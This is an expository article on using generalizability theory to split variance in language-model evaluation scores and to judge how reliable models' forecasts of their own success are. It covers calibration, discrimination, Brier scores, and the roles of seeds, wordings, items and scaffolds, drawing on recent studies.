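# Decomposing variance in language model evaluation scores to judge how reliable forecasts of success are

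## What counts as a reliable forecast of a model's success?

A success forecast for a language model is a probability, stated before the model attempts a problem, that the attempt will succeed. The model can give this probability when asked, or an evaluator can estimate it from the model's past results. Evaluators check both kinds of forecast against evaluation scores, which vary for reasons unrelated to the forecaster. For example, a model that solves a problem once may fail on the next try or when the problem is worded differently. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, splits the variation in scores among sources like these, which helps evaluators judge whether a forecaster would be about as accurate in a second test.

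*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a model that estimated its chance of success at 72% before attempting a patch and 92% after completing it, but the patch failed.

The failure alone is weak evidence that 80% was a bad forecast. A model that fixes this bug in 80% of attempts will still fail 20% of the time, while one that fixes it in only 30% will fail 70% of the time. The failure therefore favours the lower rate by 3.5 to 1, and a developer who initially considered the two rates equally likely should now put about 78% on a bad forecast and 22% on bad luck. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a World Meteorological Organization panel, warns that a single probabilistic forecast is generally difficult to verify and recommends scoring forecasts in sets. Ten attempts at the same bug would provide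 much stronger evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed three times or fewer in less than one in a thousand such tests.

Repetition helps only once it is clear which success rate the 80% forecast refers to. Suppose the model fixes this bug 80% of the time from the developer's exact bug report, 60% of the time averaged over other ways of writing the report, and 35% of the time across similar bugs. The forecast is then exactly right, 20 points too high, or 45 points too high, depending on which rate the developer wanted to know. Kaddour and colleagues define their target as the probability that an agent built on a particular model succeeds at a particular problem, given the information available when someone asks for the forecast. This definition specifies the model and the problem, but not which phrasings and surrounding software the probability averages over.

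A forecast made before an attempt begins is in practice a forecast about the problem, in this wording and under these settings, even if the developer meant it to cover only that one attempt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates three reasons why an agent's confidence might track its results: the problem is easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is nearly over. Every attempt at a problem starts from the same observation, so confidence at the outset can reflect little except how hard the problem is.

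### Models, items and runs

A *model* is the trained network, and an *item* is one question or problem, such as the bug. A *task* is a family of items of one kind, such as a benchmark or bug fixing in general, though papers on agents mostly use "task" for a single item. A *run* is one attempt by a model at one item. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that each item has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another, and that a model may pass an item in one run and fail it in the next.

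*Seed* is shorthand for anything that makes repeated runs differ under the same settings, most obviously random sampling of the model's words. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each item five times, with random sampling turned off where the model allowed it. They attributed the remaining differences to factors such as floating-point arithmetic and server load.

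*Prompt wording* covers the phrasing and format of the item given to the model (for example, "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan"). A *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. The developer's 80% may therefore hold for the model in one coding tool but not in another.

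### Before and after the answer

A *self-forecast* is the model's own stated probability of success before the attempt. To collect one, *Blind Spots* (2026) shows the model only the item's instructions, without access to the working environment, and asks for a number between 0 and 1. It asks five times, averages the answers, and compares the average with the results of repeated runs. Kaddour and colleagues also let their forecasting agent read the code and its version history, but not change or run anything. Both numbers are self-forecasts, but they draw on different information, so any difference between them may partly reflect what each model could see.

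An *evaluator's forecast* comes from a person, a statistical method or another model. It can use information that the model being evaluated may never have seen, such as that model's record on similar items.

A forecast of success is a different measurement from confidence stated after an answer exists. An early paper from Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), separated the two by asking for both the probability that a particular proposed answer is true and the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, without reference to any proposed answer. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, call these "after-the-fact" and "in-advance" confidence. A reasoning model can solve a short coding item in its hidden reasoning before it states any probability, so its apparent forecast is really a review of finished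 work. To prevent this, they set the reasoning allowance to zero for their single-step items.

The distinction matters because agents get the relevant information late in a run. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' stated confidence at the final step was 15 points above their average over the first 70% of the run when the run succeeded, and 6 points below it when the run failed. Accurate confidence at the last step is therefore poor evidence of accurate confidence at the first. Human studies show a similar pattern. In *Metacognition about the past and future*, volunteers' confidence before answering distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, while their confidence afterwards did better. The parallel is loose because a model normally reads the item before forecasting, whereas people in a comparable experiment gave advance ratings before seeing the stimulus (Otomo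 and Kawachi, 2026, *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*).

### Scoring five forecasts

A small invented example illustrates the standard measures. A model forecasts its success on five bugs, then attempts each one once. Bug A is the developer's.

| Bug | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 (failed) | 0.64 |
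| B | 0.9 | 1 (fixed) | 0.01 |
| C | 0.8 | 1 (fixed) | 0.04 |
| D | 0.6 | 1 (fixed) | 0.16 |
| E | 0.4 | 0 (failed) | 0.16 |

*Overconfidence* is the average forecast minus the observed success rate. The forecasts average 0.70 and the model fixed three of five bugs, so overconfidence is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10.

Forecasts have good *calibration* if about 80% of the items given a forecast of 80% succeed, and likewise at every other level. This is a stricter requirement than a correct average. The usual summary is *expected calibration error*, or ECE, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) adopted as its main measure. Forecasts are grouped into bins by value, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's average forecast and its success rate, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. With ten bins of equal width, A and C share a bin with an average forecast of 0.8 and a success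 rate of 0.5, a gap of 0.3. The other three forecasts are each in a bin of their own, with gaps of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The ECE is (2 × 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.30.

Most of this high value comes from the binning. A forecast alone in its bin can match its outcome only if it is 0 or 1, so bins with few forecasts tend to raise the ECE. With two bins, split at 0.5, the same five forecasts have an ECE of 0.10.

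*Discrimination* is the ability of forecasts to rank successes above failures, whatever their general level. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Three successes and two failures make six pairs. The success has the higher forecast in four pairs, success C ties with failure A in another, and success D has a lower forecast than A in the last. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) counts a tie as half, which gives an AUROC of 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Halving every forecast would leave AUROC at 0.75 but turn overconfidence of 0.10 into underconfidence of 0.25.

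The *Brier score* depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)², where pᵢ is the forecast for item i and yᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, and here the score is 1.01 / 5 = 0.202. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Brier (1950) devised it for the United States Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large as today's.

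Now compare a forecaster who says 0.6 for every bug, which happens to be the average success rate.

| Measure | The five forecasts | 0.6 for every bug | The five forecasts, had the fix for A worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0.30 | 0 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.082 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between bugs. A developer with time to delegate only two of the five would have to pick at random and could expect 1.2 fixes. If the developer instead picked the two bugs with the highest varied forecasts, tossing a coin between A and C, the expected number would be 1.5. Brier showed in 1950 that the best constant forecast is the base rate, and he cautioned that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities does not establish how useful the forecasts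 are.

The last column is more worrying. The forecaster is the same, but because one run on one bug had the opposite result, it now appears underconfident instead of overconfident, and its discrimination rises from middling to perfect. Five items is a very small test, but a larger test with a single run per item has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

"Reliability" has different meanings in different fields. Meteorologists use it for calibration, while *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) lists it among the names psychologists give to discrimination. In measurement statistics, it means that a score would be about the same if someone repeated the measurement. A forecaster can do well on all four measures in one test and still lack reliability in this last sense, if a new set of runs, wordings or items would produce a different verdict.

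### Who needs the forecasts

Rabanser and colleagues divide the reliability of an AI agent into four parts, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering. Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats an item. Robustness is whether it can handle faults, changed data formats and rephrased instructions. Predictability is whether its confidence tracks its success, which they measure as one minus the Brier score. Safety is how often and how badly it does harm. Their overall score averages the first three and reports safety separately, because averaging could hide rare disasters.

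Rabanser and colleagues argue that predictability lets users decide whether to act on an agent's work, verify it or defer to someone else. Calibration matters most to a user with a fixed threshold. If a failed patch costs four times what a good one is worth, delegation is profitable only above a success rate of 80%, so acting on an overconfident model's 80% forecasts will lose money on average. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a team that automatically blocks code changes when a reviewing agent is more than 85% confident of a bug, then finds that the agent's 90% warnings are right only 55% of the time. Discrimination matters to a user who can only rank the work by confidence. That user can accept the most confident half and send the rest to a person, even if the percentages are wrong.

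Reliable forecasts of an agent's success matter more when nobody is checking its work. A programmer who reads every suggestion will catch many failures that nobody predicted, but an unattended customer-service agent has no one to catch them. Barkan and colleagues add that an agent carrying out a cyberattack risks detection each time an action fails, so it would be more dangerous if it could foresee its failures.

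Rabanser and colleagues studied 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration was noticeably better in the recent ones. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service items, but not on GAIA, where agents answer questions by searching the web and handling files. People who use the newer models for work like GAIA's therefore get a fair idea of how often the model will succeed, but little warning about which items it will fail.

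Two features of the study limit what it shows about forecasts. The researchers asked for confidence after the agent had finished, with the whole run in view, and their questions included whether it had met any errors. The results are therefore much more useful for deciding whether to trust completed work than for deciding whether to start it. Their printed formula for AUROC also gives no credit for ties, so an agent that always stated the same confidence would score 0 instead of the conventional 0.5. Such uniform confidence is plausible, since Kaddour and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's advance forecasts averaged 99%.

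Predictability and consistency are also difficult to treat as separate properties. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on an item as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always solves the same 60% of items scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of solving each item scores 0.04. A forecaster could in principle learn which items the first agent solves. For the second agent, the best possible forecast is 0.6 on every item, which is the constant forecast and has an AUROC of 0.5. An agent may therefore score poorly on predictability because its results are largely chance, even if it estimates its own chances of success accurately.

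## How does generalizability theory split score variance?

An agent that always solves the same 60% of items and an agent with a 60% chance of solving each item have the same score variance, because any set of 0 and 1 scores that averages 0.6 has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The first agent's variance comes entirely from differences between items, and the second's comes entirely from luck. Most real agents fall between these two, and their scores also depend on prompt wording, so evaluators need a way to work out how much variance each source contributes.

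Generalizability theory began as a way to split score variance in tests of people. Shavelson and Webb's review, *Generalizability Theory*, dates the first article to 1963. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out the full theory in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and Brennan gave an extended treatment in *Generalizability Theory* (2001). The theory builds on classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus one error term, X = T + E. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, writes the newer version as X = T + E₁ + E₂ + ⋯, with a separate term for each source of error.

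A single error term makes a longer test appear to reduce every kind of error. Brennan's 1992 teaching module on the theory illustrates this problem using an invented writing test with three essay prompts, two raters and a reliability of 0.74. The classical Spearman–Brown formula predicts that doubling the number of prompts would raise reliability to 0.85. Using separate error terms for prompts and raters gives 0.82, because extra prompts don't reduce the error from disagreements between the same two raters.

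### Choosing the signal and the universe

An analyst must first choose the *object of measurement*, the thing whose differences count as signal, because the data cannot determine it. A leaderboard ranks models, so models are its object of measurement. Items, wordings and runs are then *facets*, conditions of measurement that could have been different. For someone forecasting which items a model will solve, items are the object of measurement, so the differences between items that a leaderboard tries to average away become the signal.

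The other choice is the *universe of generalization*, the set of conditions over which the score should hold. An object's average over that universe is its *universe score*, which replaces the true score of classical theory. The developer with the bug report could choose from three universes: the exact report, other ways of writing it, and similar bugs. The success rates of 80%, 60% and 35% were the model's universe scores in each, respectively.

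A facet is *random* if the conditions in the test stand for a larger set, and *fixed* if a repeat of the test would use the same ones. In Brennan's writing test, treating the three prompts as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88 without any new data. The coefficient rises because some people write unusually well on a particular prompt, which counts as error if the prompts are a sample of many but as signal if no other prompts matter. The higher coefficient therefore applies only to scores on those three prompts. At least one facet has to be random because, as Brennan points out, there would otherwise be no error by definition.

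Whether to fix a facet depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (Huebner, Skar and Huang) discusses eight scales for rating school essays, which might cover everything that matters in native-language teaching but be only a sample of the possible scales for writing in general. Similarly, a company that puts every request into one template can treat the prompt's wording as fixed, but the maker of a public chatbot can't.

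*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all questions of a similar kind. Items are treated as fixed for benchmark accuracy and as random for generalized accuracy.

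Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that the usual margin of error, based on the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy. It is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes uncertainty from sampling new questions, while the benchmark's questions are fixed. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which is the measure a developer needs when choosing a model for new work.

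Two facets are *crossed* if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other, as when a model attempts every item in every wording. A facet is *nested* in another if each of its conditions occurs with only one condition of the other. Items are nested in tasks, since a customer-service item does not also appear in a coding benchmark. Runs are nested in combinations of model, item and wording, because one model's third run at fixing a bug does not correspond to another model's third run.

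### Models, items, wordings and runs

Suppose that several models attempt the same items in the same wordings, with repeated runs. Each score is a sum of effects:

Y = μ + m + i + w + (mi) + (mw) + (iw) + (miw) + r

Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and μ is the overall success rate. Single letters are the effects of the model, the item and the wording, and r is the effect of the run. Letters in brackets are *interactions*, which are effects of a particular combination beyond what its parts would predict. The effects are uncorrelated, so the total variance is the sum of their variances, which are called *variance components*.

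The values in the table are invented and add up to 0.240, the variance of scores that average 0.6. The last column shows which components count as error when models are the object of measurement.

| Component | In words | Variance | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models succeed more often overall | 0.010 | Signal |
| Item | Some items are harder for every model | 0.080 | Error in level only |
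| Wording | Some wordings help or hurt every model on every item | 0.001 | Error in level only |
| Model × item | A model is unusually good or bad at a particular item | 0.040 | Error in ranking and level |
| Model × wording | A model is unusually good or bad with a particular wording | 0.002 | Error in ranking and level |
| Item × wording | A wording makes a particular item easier or harder for every model | 0.004 | Error in level only |
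| Model × item × wording | A model has trouble with one item in one wording | 0.013 | Error in ranking and level |
| Run | Repeated runs differ under the same settings | 0.090 | Error in ranking and level |

An unusually hard set of items lowers every model's score by the same amount, so the scores underestimate how often the models succeed, but the ranking does not change. An item that is hard for only one model affects both that model's score and the ranking.

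Evaluators differ on which facets they treat as random. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats items and wordings as random but models as fixed, because evaluators usually choose models deliberately and seldom want to generalize to a population of them. For agents, Messing counts each scaffold as another wording. This keeps the number of facets down, but an evaluator would need to separate the instructions from the tools to find out which caused a failure.

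### Predicting the reliability of a planned test

A *G-study* (generalizability study) estimates the variance components. A *D-study* (decision study) then uses them to predict how reliable a planned test would be. The rule is to divide each component by the number of conditions that the test averages over. With nᵢ items, n_w wordings and n_r runs of each combination, the error variance that affects rankings is

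σ²(δ) = σ²(mi)/nᵢ + σ²(mw)/n_w + σ²(miw)/(nᵢn_w) + σ²(r)/(nᵢn_wn_r)

and the error variance that affects levels is

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(i)/nᵢ + σ²(w)/n_w + σ²(iw)/(nᵢn_w)

The *generalizability coefficient*, Eρ², is signal variance divided by the sum of signal variance and σ²(δ). The *dependability coefficient*, Φ, replaces σ²(δ) with σ²(Δ), which is never smaller, so Φ is never higher than Eρ². *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) explains that Eρ² is approximately the correlation between scores from two tests built in the same way, each with its own sample of conditions.

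With 200 items, each run once in the same wording, the ranking error is 0.040/200 + 0.002/1 + 0.013/200 + 0.090/200 = 0.0027. Eρ² is therefore 0.010/0.0127 = 0.79. Errors that affect only the level add 0.0014, which gives a Φ of 0.71.

Nearly three-quarters of the ranking error comes from the model × wording component, although it makes up less than 1% of the variance of a single score. The test averages the larger components over 200 items but uses only one wording. A component's share of single-score variance is therefore a poor guide to how much error it adds to a finished test.

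| Design | Runs per model | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one wording, one run | 200 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 200 items, one wording, five runs | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 items, one wording, one run | 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 200 items, each in all five wordings, one run | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 200 items, 40 in each of five wordings, one run | 200 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts an Eρ² of 0.95 for 1,000 items. The true figure is 0.82, and adding more items in the same wording could not raise it above 0.83. Using 200 items, each in five wordings, raises it to 0.93 with the same number of runs. In the last row, dividing the items among five wordings gives 0.90 with no more runs than the original test. These results depend on the invented components, and a benchmark with a smaller model × wording component would gain less from extra wordings.

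Brennan (2003) warns that coefficients should be reported with error variances, partly because equal gains in a coefficient are not equally hard to achieve. When items are the only facet, raising the coefficient from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more items, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more. Standard errors are easier to interpret. With 200 items, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is 7.4 percentage points when each item appears in one wording and 3.7 when each appears in all five.

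The same variance components give a different Eρ² if the object of measurement changes. Someone forecasting which items a typical model will solve can count both the item and model × item components as signal, totaling 0.120. With one run in one wording, the errors that reorder items for that model are the item × wording, three-way and run components, totaling 0.107. Eρ² is then 0.120/0.227 = 0.53. The test therefore ranks models fairly well but is much less reliable for forecasting which items any one of them can solve.

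### Estimating the components

The simplest case has one facet, with each model attempting each item once. Suppose three models attempt four items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 |

The usual method starts from *mean squares*, which measure how far averages or individual scores are from their expected values if a source had no effect. In the formulas, n_m is the number of models and nᵢ is the number of items.

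- For models, add up the squared differences between each model's average and the overall average, multiply by nᵢ and divide by n_m − 1. This gives 4 × (0.25² + 0² + 0.25²) / 2 = 0.250.
- For items, do the same with item averages, multiplying by n_m and dividing by nᵢ − 1. This gives 0.556.
- For the remainder, take each score, subtract its model's average and its item's average, and add the overall average. The squares of the results add up to 0.833, and dividing by (n_m − 1)(nᵢ − 1) = 6 gives 0.139.

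The mean square for models overestimates the model component. Even equally good models would have different averages on four items, because each average includes some of the remainder. In expectation, the mean square for models equals the remainder's variance plus nᵢ times the model component. The remainder's estimated variance is 0.139, so the estimate of the model component is (0.250 − 0.139)/4 = 0.028. By the same reasoning, the estimate of the item component is (0.556 − 0.139)/3 = 0.139. Eρ² for this four-item test is 0.028/(0.028 + 0.139/4) = 0.44.

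Estimates from so few scores are unstable. If model B had also solved item 3, the estimated model component would have doubled to 0.056. The subtraction can also produce a negative estimate, although a variance cannot be negative. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows the common practice of setting negative estimates to zero.

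These formulas assume a complete table. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested how scaffolds affect models' results on safety benchmarks, lacked one model's score on one benchmark and dropped that model from the calculation. *Mixed models*, which are regressions with both fixed and random effects, can use incomplete tables. Messing and the NCME slides both fit them by restricted maximum likelihood, a standard way to estimate all the variance components together. Keller and colleagues use *generalized* linear mixed models, which suit scores that are either 0 or 1. In NIST's comparison, these gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but they require more assumptions about the data.

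Bayesian fits add a *prior*, which states which values are plausible before seeing the data, and return a range of plausible values for each component. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is a Bayesian framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute that models runs within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains. The estimate for one group also uses data from similar groups, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common because a single item in some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run. With so little data, the results may depend considerably on the prior, so it is worth trying more than one.

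### The trouble with a single run or a single wording

Model A was the only one to solve item 3. It may be unusually good at that item, or it may have been lucky. We can't tell which from one run per cell, because the remainder combines the model × item interaction with run noise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, concludes that only repeated runs can separate them. Differences between runs in the same cell are then run noise, and any model × item pattern that persists across runs is interaction.

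Collecting more scores does not separate the highest-order interaction from error if each cell still has only one score. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability* had 14,400 scores, but only one in each cell, so the two remained mixed.

Mixing interactions with run noise is harmless for an evaluator who only wants to rank models from one run per item, since both shrink as the number of items grows. The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to repeat runs, because averaging over runs reduces only the run noise. In the invented example with one wording, the remainder is 0.040 + 0.013 + 0.090 = 0.143, where only the 0.090 is run noise. Averaging five runs reduces the remainder to 0.071, whereas it would fall to 0.029 if all of it were run noise. The distinction also matters to forecasters, who can hope to predict the interaction but not the run noise.

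When a G-study uses only one wording, the model × wording component cannot be separated from the model component, so it counts as signal. In the example, an evaluator who used one wording would estimate the model component at 0.012 instead of 0.010 and report an Eρ² of 0.94 for 200 items. That value is correct for that wording alone. Eρ² for the wider universe of wordings is 0.79, and the evaluator could not detect the difference from the data. The NCME slides call this "the problem of one", and it applies equally to an agent benchmark that uses a single scaffold.

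### Scores of 0 and 1

Most evaluation scores are either 0 or 1, so run noise depends on the success rate. If a model solves an item with probability p, its scores on repeated runs have a variance of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%, and zero when p is 0% or 100%. The run component is the average of p(1 − p) over all combinations of model, item and wording. In the example it is 0.090, the value it would have if every success rate were either 10% or 90%.

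Two tasks with the same average score therefore have the same total variance, but that variance can divide differently. NIST's summary compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether arguments are logically valid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their performance varied more between questions. Learning which questions are hard would therefore improve forecasts more on the penguin task than on "Formal Fallacies", where more of the failures are due to chance. NIST splits the variance only into differences between questions and variation within them, so its analysis does not show how much either task depends on wording.

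Variance shares also depend on the scale used. Many statistical models for binary scores, including those of Keller and colleagues and HiBayES, use *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. Suppose one language model is better than another by 1 unit of log-odds on every item. On items where the weaker model succeeds 50% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 73% of the time. On items where the weaker one succeeds 95% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 98% of the time. The advantage shrinks from 23 percentage points to 3, so the probability scale shows a model × item interaction that is absent on the log-odds scale.

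Both scales are valid, but a variance share on one can't be compared directly with a share on the other. When Messing analysed the same multiple-choice results both ways, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score on the ordinary scale and 6.1% on the log-odds scale. The log-odds components also exclude run noise, because chance enters only when a success rate produces an actual result. The Stanford chapter describes reliability on that scale as an ideal, available only to someone who could observe the log-odds directly. The probability scale is more useful for forecasts because the Brier score measures squared errors in probabilities. An evaluator can still fit a model in log-odds and convert its predictions to probabilities before splitting the variance.

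Coefficient names also need checking, because the Stanford chapter uses "generalizability coefficient" for the model component divided by the total variance of a single score. This counts item difficulty as error, so in Brennan's terms it is Φ for a test with one item and one run. In the invented example it would be 0.04, even though a 200-item test reaches 0.71.

### Small and hand-picked samples

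The precision of a variance component depends on the number of conditions used to estimate it, and evaluators often have thousands of scores but only a handful of models, wordings or scaffolds. Suppose an evaluator could measure the effects of four wordings perfectly, and those effects followed a normal distribution. The 95% confidence interval for the wording component would still run from about 0.3 to 14 times the estimate. With 22 models, the interval for the model component would run from about 0.6 to 2 times the estimate.

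*Safety Under Scaffolding* estimated Eρ² at 0.25 from five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks. Repeatedly resampling the five models gave a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be pure noise or quite dependable. The study also projected that 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise the coefficient to 0.51, but that projection is subject to the same uncertainty.

The best remedy is to test more conditions, even if that means fewer runs of each. If this is impossible, the evaluator can treat the facet as fixed and report the score under each condition, without claiming anything about untested conditions. A Bayesian fit can also keep estimates within a sensible range and show how uncertain they are.

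Wordings pose a further problem because nobody draws them at random from all possible wordings. Evaluators write a few or ask a model to paraphrase, and the results may be more alike or more varied than what users type. Messing requires every wording in a study to measure the same thing, with the same content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. One of the five wordings in the multiple-choice test failed this standard because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter. As a result, many responses were cut off before giving an answer. Scoring these as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

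Excluding that wording makes sense when measuring knowledge, but less clearly when forecasting success in everyday use, where people do leave out instructions. A wording component therefore means little unless the evaluator describes how they produced and selected the wordings. Where possible, the wordings should come from real users' requests.

The size of the model component depends on which models a study includes. A study with both weak and strong models will find a large model component, and so a high coefficient, even if the test is noisy. In the invented example, the models' universe scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. For a group of leading models with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same 200-item test with the same errors would have an Eρ² of 0.48 instead of 0.79. The Stanford chapter describes an extreme case where every item is easy for the best models. The benchmark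 can then have a high overall coefficient but be almost useless for telling those models apart.

An evaluator can check for this by leaving out one model at a time, or by repeating the analysis on only the models someone might choose between. It also helps to report the standard error in percentage points. In this example it is the same for both groups, so a reader can compare it directly with the gap between two models.

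## How much do seeds, wording, items and tasks each contribute?

In most evaluations analysed this way, run noise and differences between items account for most of the variance in a single score. Rewording an item usually affects accuracy less, although it can be the largest source of error in a finished benchmark score. Each study varied some factors and held others constant, so their shares of variance are seldom directly comparable.

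### Seeds

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest set of repeated agent runs. It tested three open-weight models, each in two scaffolds and at two temperature settings. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and at 0 it should always pick the most likely one.) Each of the 12 combinations attempted every problem in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. This benchmark has 500 software problems from GitHub, with automated tests that check each fix. The gap between the best and worst of the ten overall scores was 2.2 percentage points in the steadiest combination and 6.0 in the least steady.

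The standard deviation is a better guide than the range, which tends to widen as runs accumulate. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 for a 1-point improvement. A 2-point lead from one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence that the leader is better.

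Setting the temperature to 0 instead of the value the model's developers recommend did not lower the standard deviation in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. Hardware and server effects still make runs differ. The model DeepSWE-preview also did much worse at temperature 0, falling from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold.

Small early differences can decide the result. On one item, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words). One run then looked for a particular class in a file whose location it had assumed, and eventually inserted its code in the wrong place. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the item. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length, so a forecast made before the attempt can't account for which path the agent will follow.

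The standard deviation is only 1.5 points because averaging over 500 items removes most of the luck, which matters much more on a single item. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of items on average in the R2E-Gym scaffold. Five attempts per item would produce at least one success on 52.9% of items and five successes on only 15.5%, leaving 37.4% with mixed results.

Those figures bound the run noise. An item with success rate p has run-noise variance p(1 − p), and five runs give mixed results with probability 5p(1 − p)[1 − p(1 − p)]. Since p(1 − p) is never above 0.25 and 37.4% of items had mixed results, the average run-noise variance must be between 0.374/5 = 0.075 and 0.374/3.75 = 0.100. The total variance of a single score is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226, so run noise makes up between 33% and 44% of it. The same calculation for Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of items in the other scaffold, gives between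 23% and 31%.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) directly measured the share of single-score variance that comes from differences between items, called the *intraclass correlation*. With one model and one wording, the rest is run noise. They ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each of the 165 items in GAIA's validation set, which has three levels of difficulty.

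| GAIA level | Items | GPT-4o: success rate | GPT-4o: run noise | GPT-5: success rate | GPT-5: run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7% | 44% | 62.3% | 23% |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 34% | 54.2% | 26% |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 70% | 44.2% | 37% |

GPT-4o's rare successes at level 3 were mostly luck, in that it seldom solved the same item consistently. The run noise includes the effects of slow web services and inconsistent grading as well as the model's own randomness. Mustahsan and colleagues counted any run that took longer than two minutes as a failure and used another model to grade the answers.

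A better model can have more run noise. On 50 items from FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several documents, GPT-5 answered 77% correctly and GPT-4o answered 64%, both with web search. Run noise was 50% of the variance for GPT-5 and 26% for GPT-4o. The share was higher for GPT-5 because it had half as much variance between items and its results on each item were somewhat less consistent. A forecaster would therefore find it harder to predict which of these items GPT-5 would solve than which GPT-4o would solve.

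The formula that Mustahsan and colleagues use for intraclass correlation takes the variance of the item averages without subtracting the run noise that remains in them. This makes items look more different than they are when runs are few, but it hardly matters with 64 runs. For GPT-4o at level 3, the estimated correlation was 0.43 after two runs and 0.30 after 64.

Evaluators who compare models also need to know how large run noise is relative to the model × item interaction. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of the score difference between two models into *prediction noise* and *data noise*, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same item, and data noise comes from the choice of items. When both models attempt the same items, the difficulty common to both cancels out, so the remaining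 data noise is the model × item interaction.

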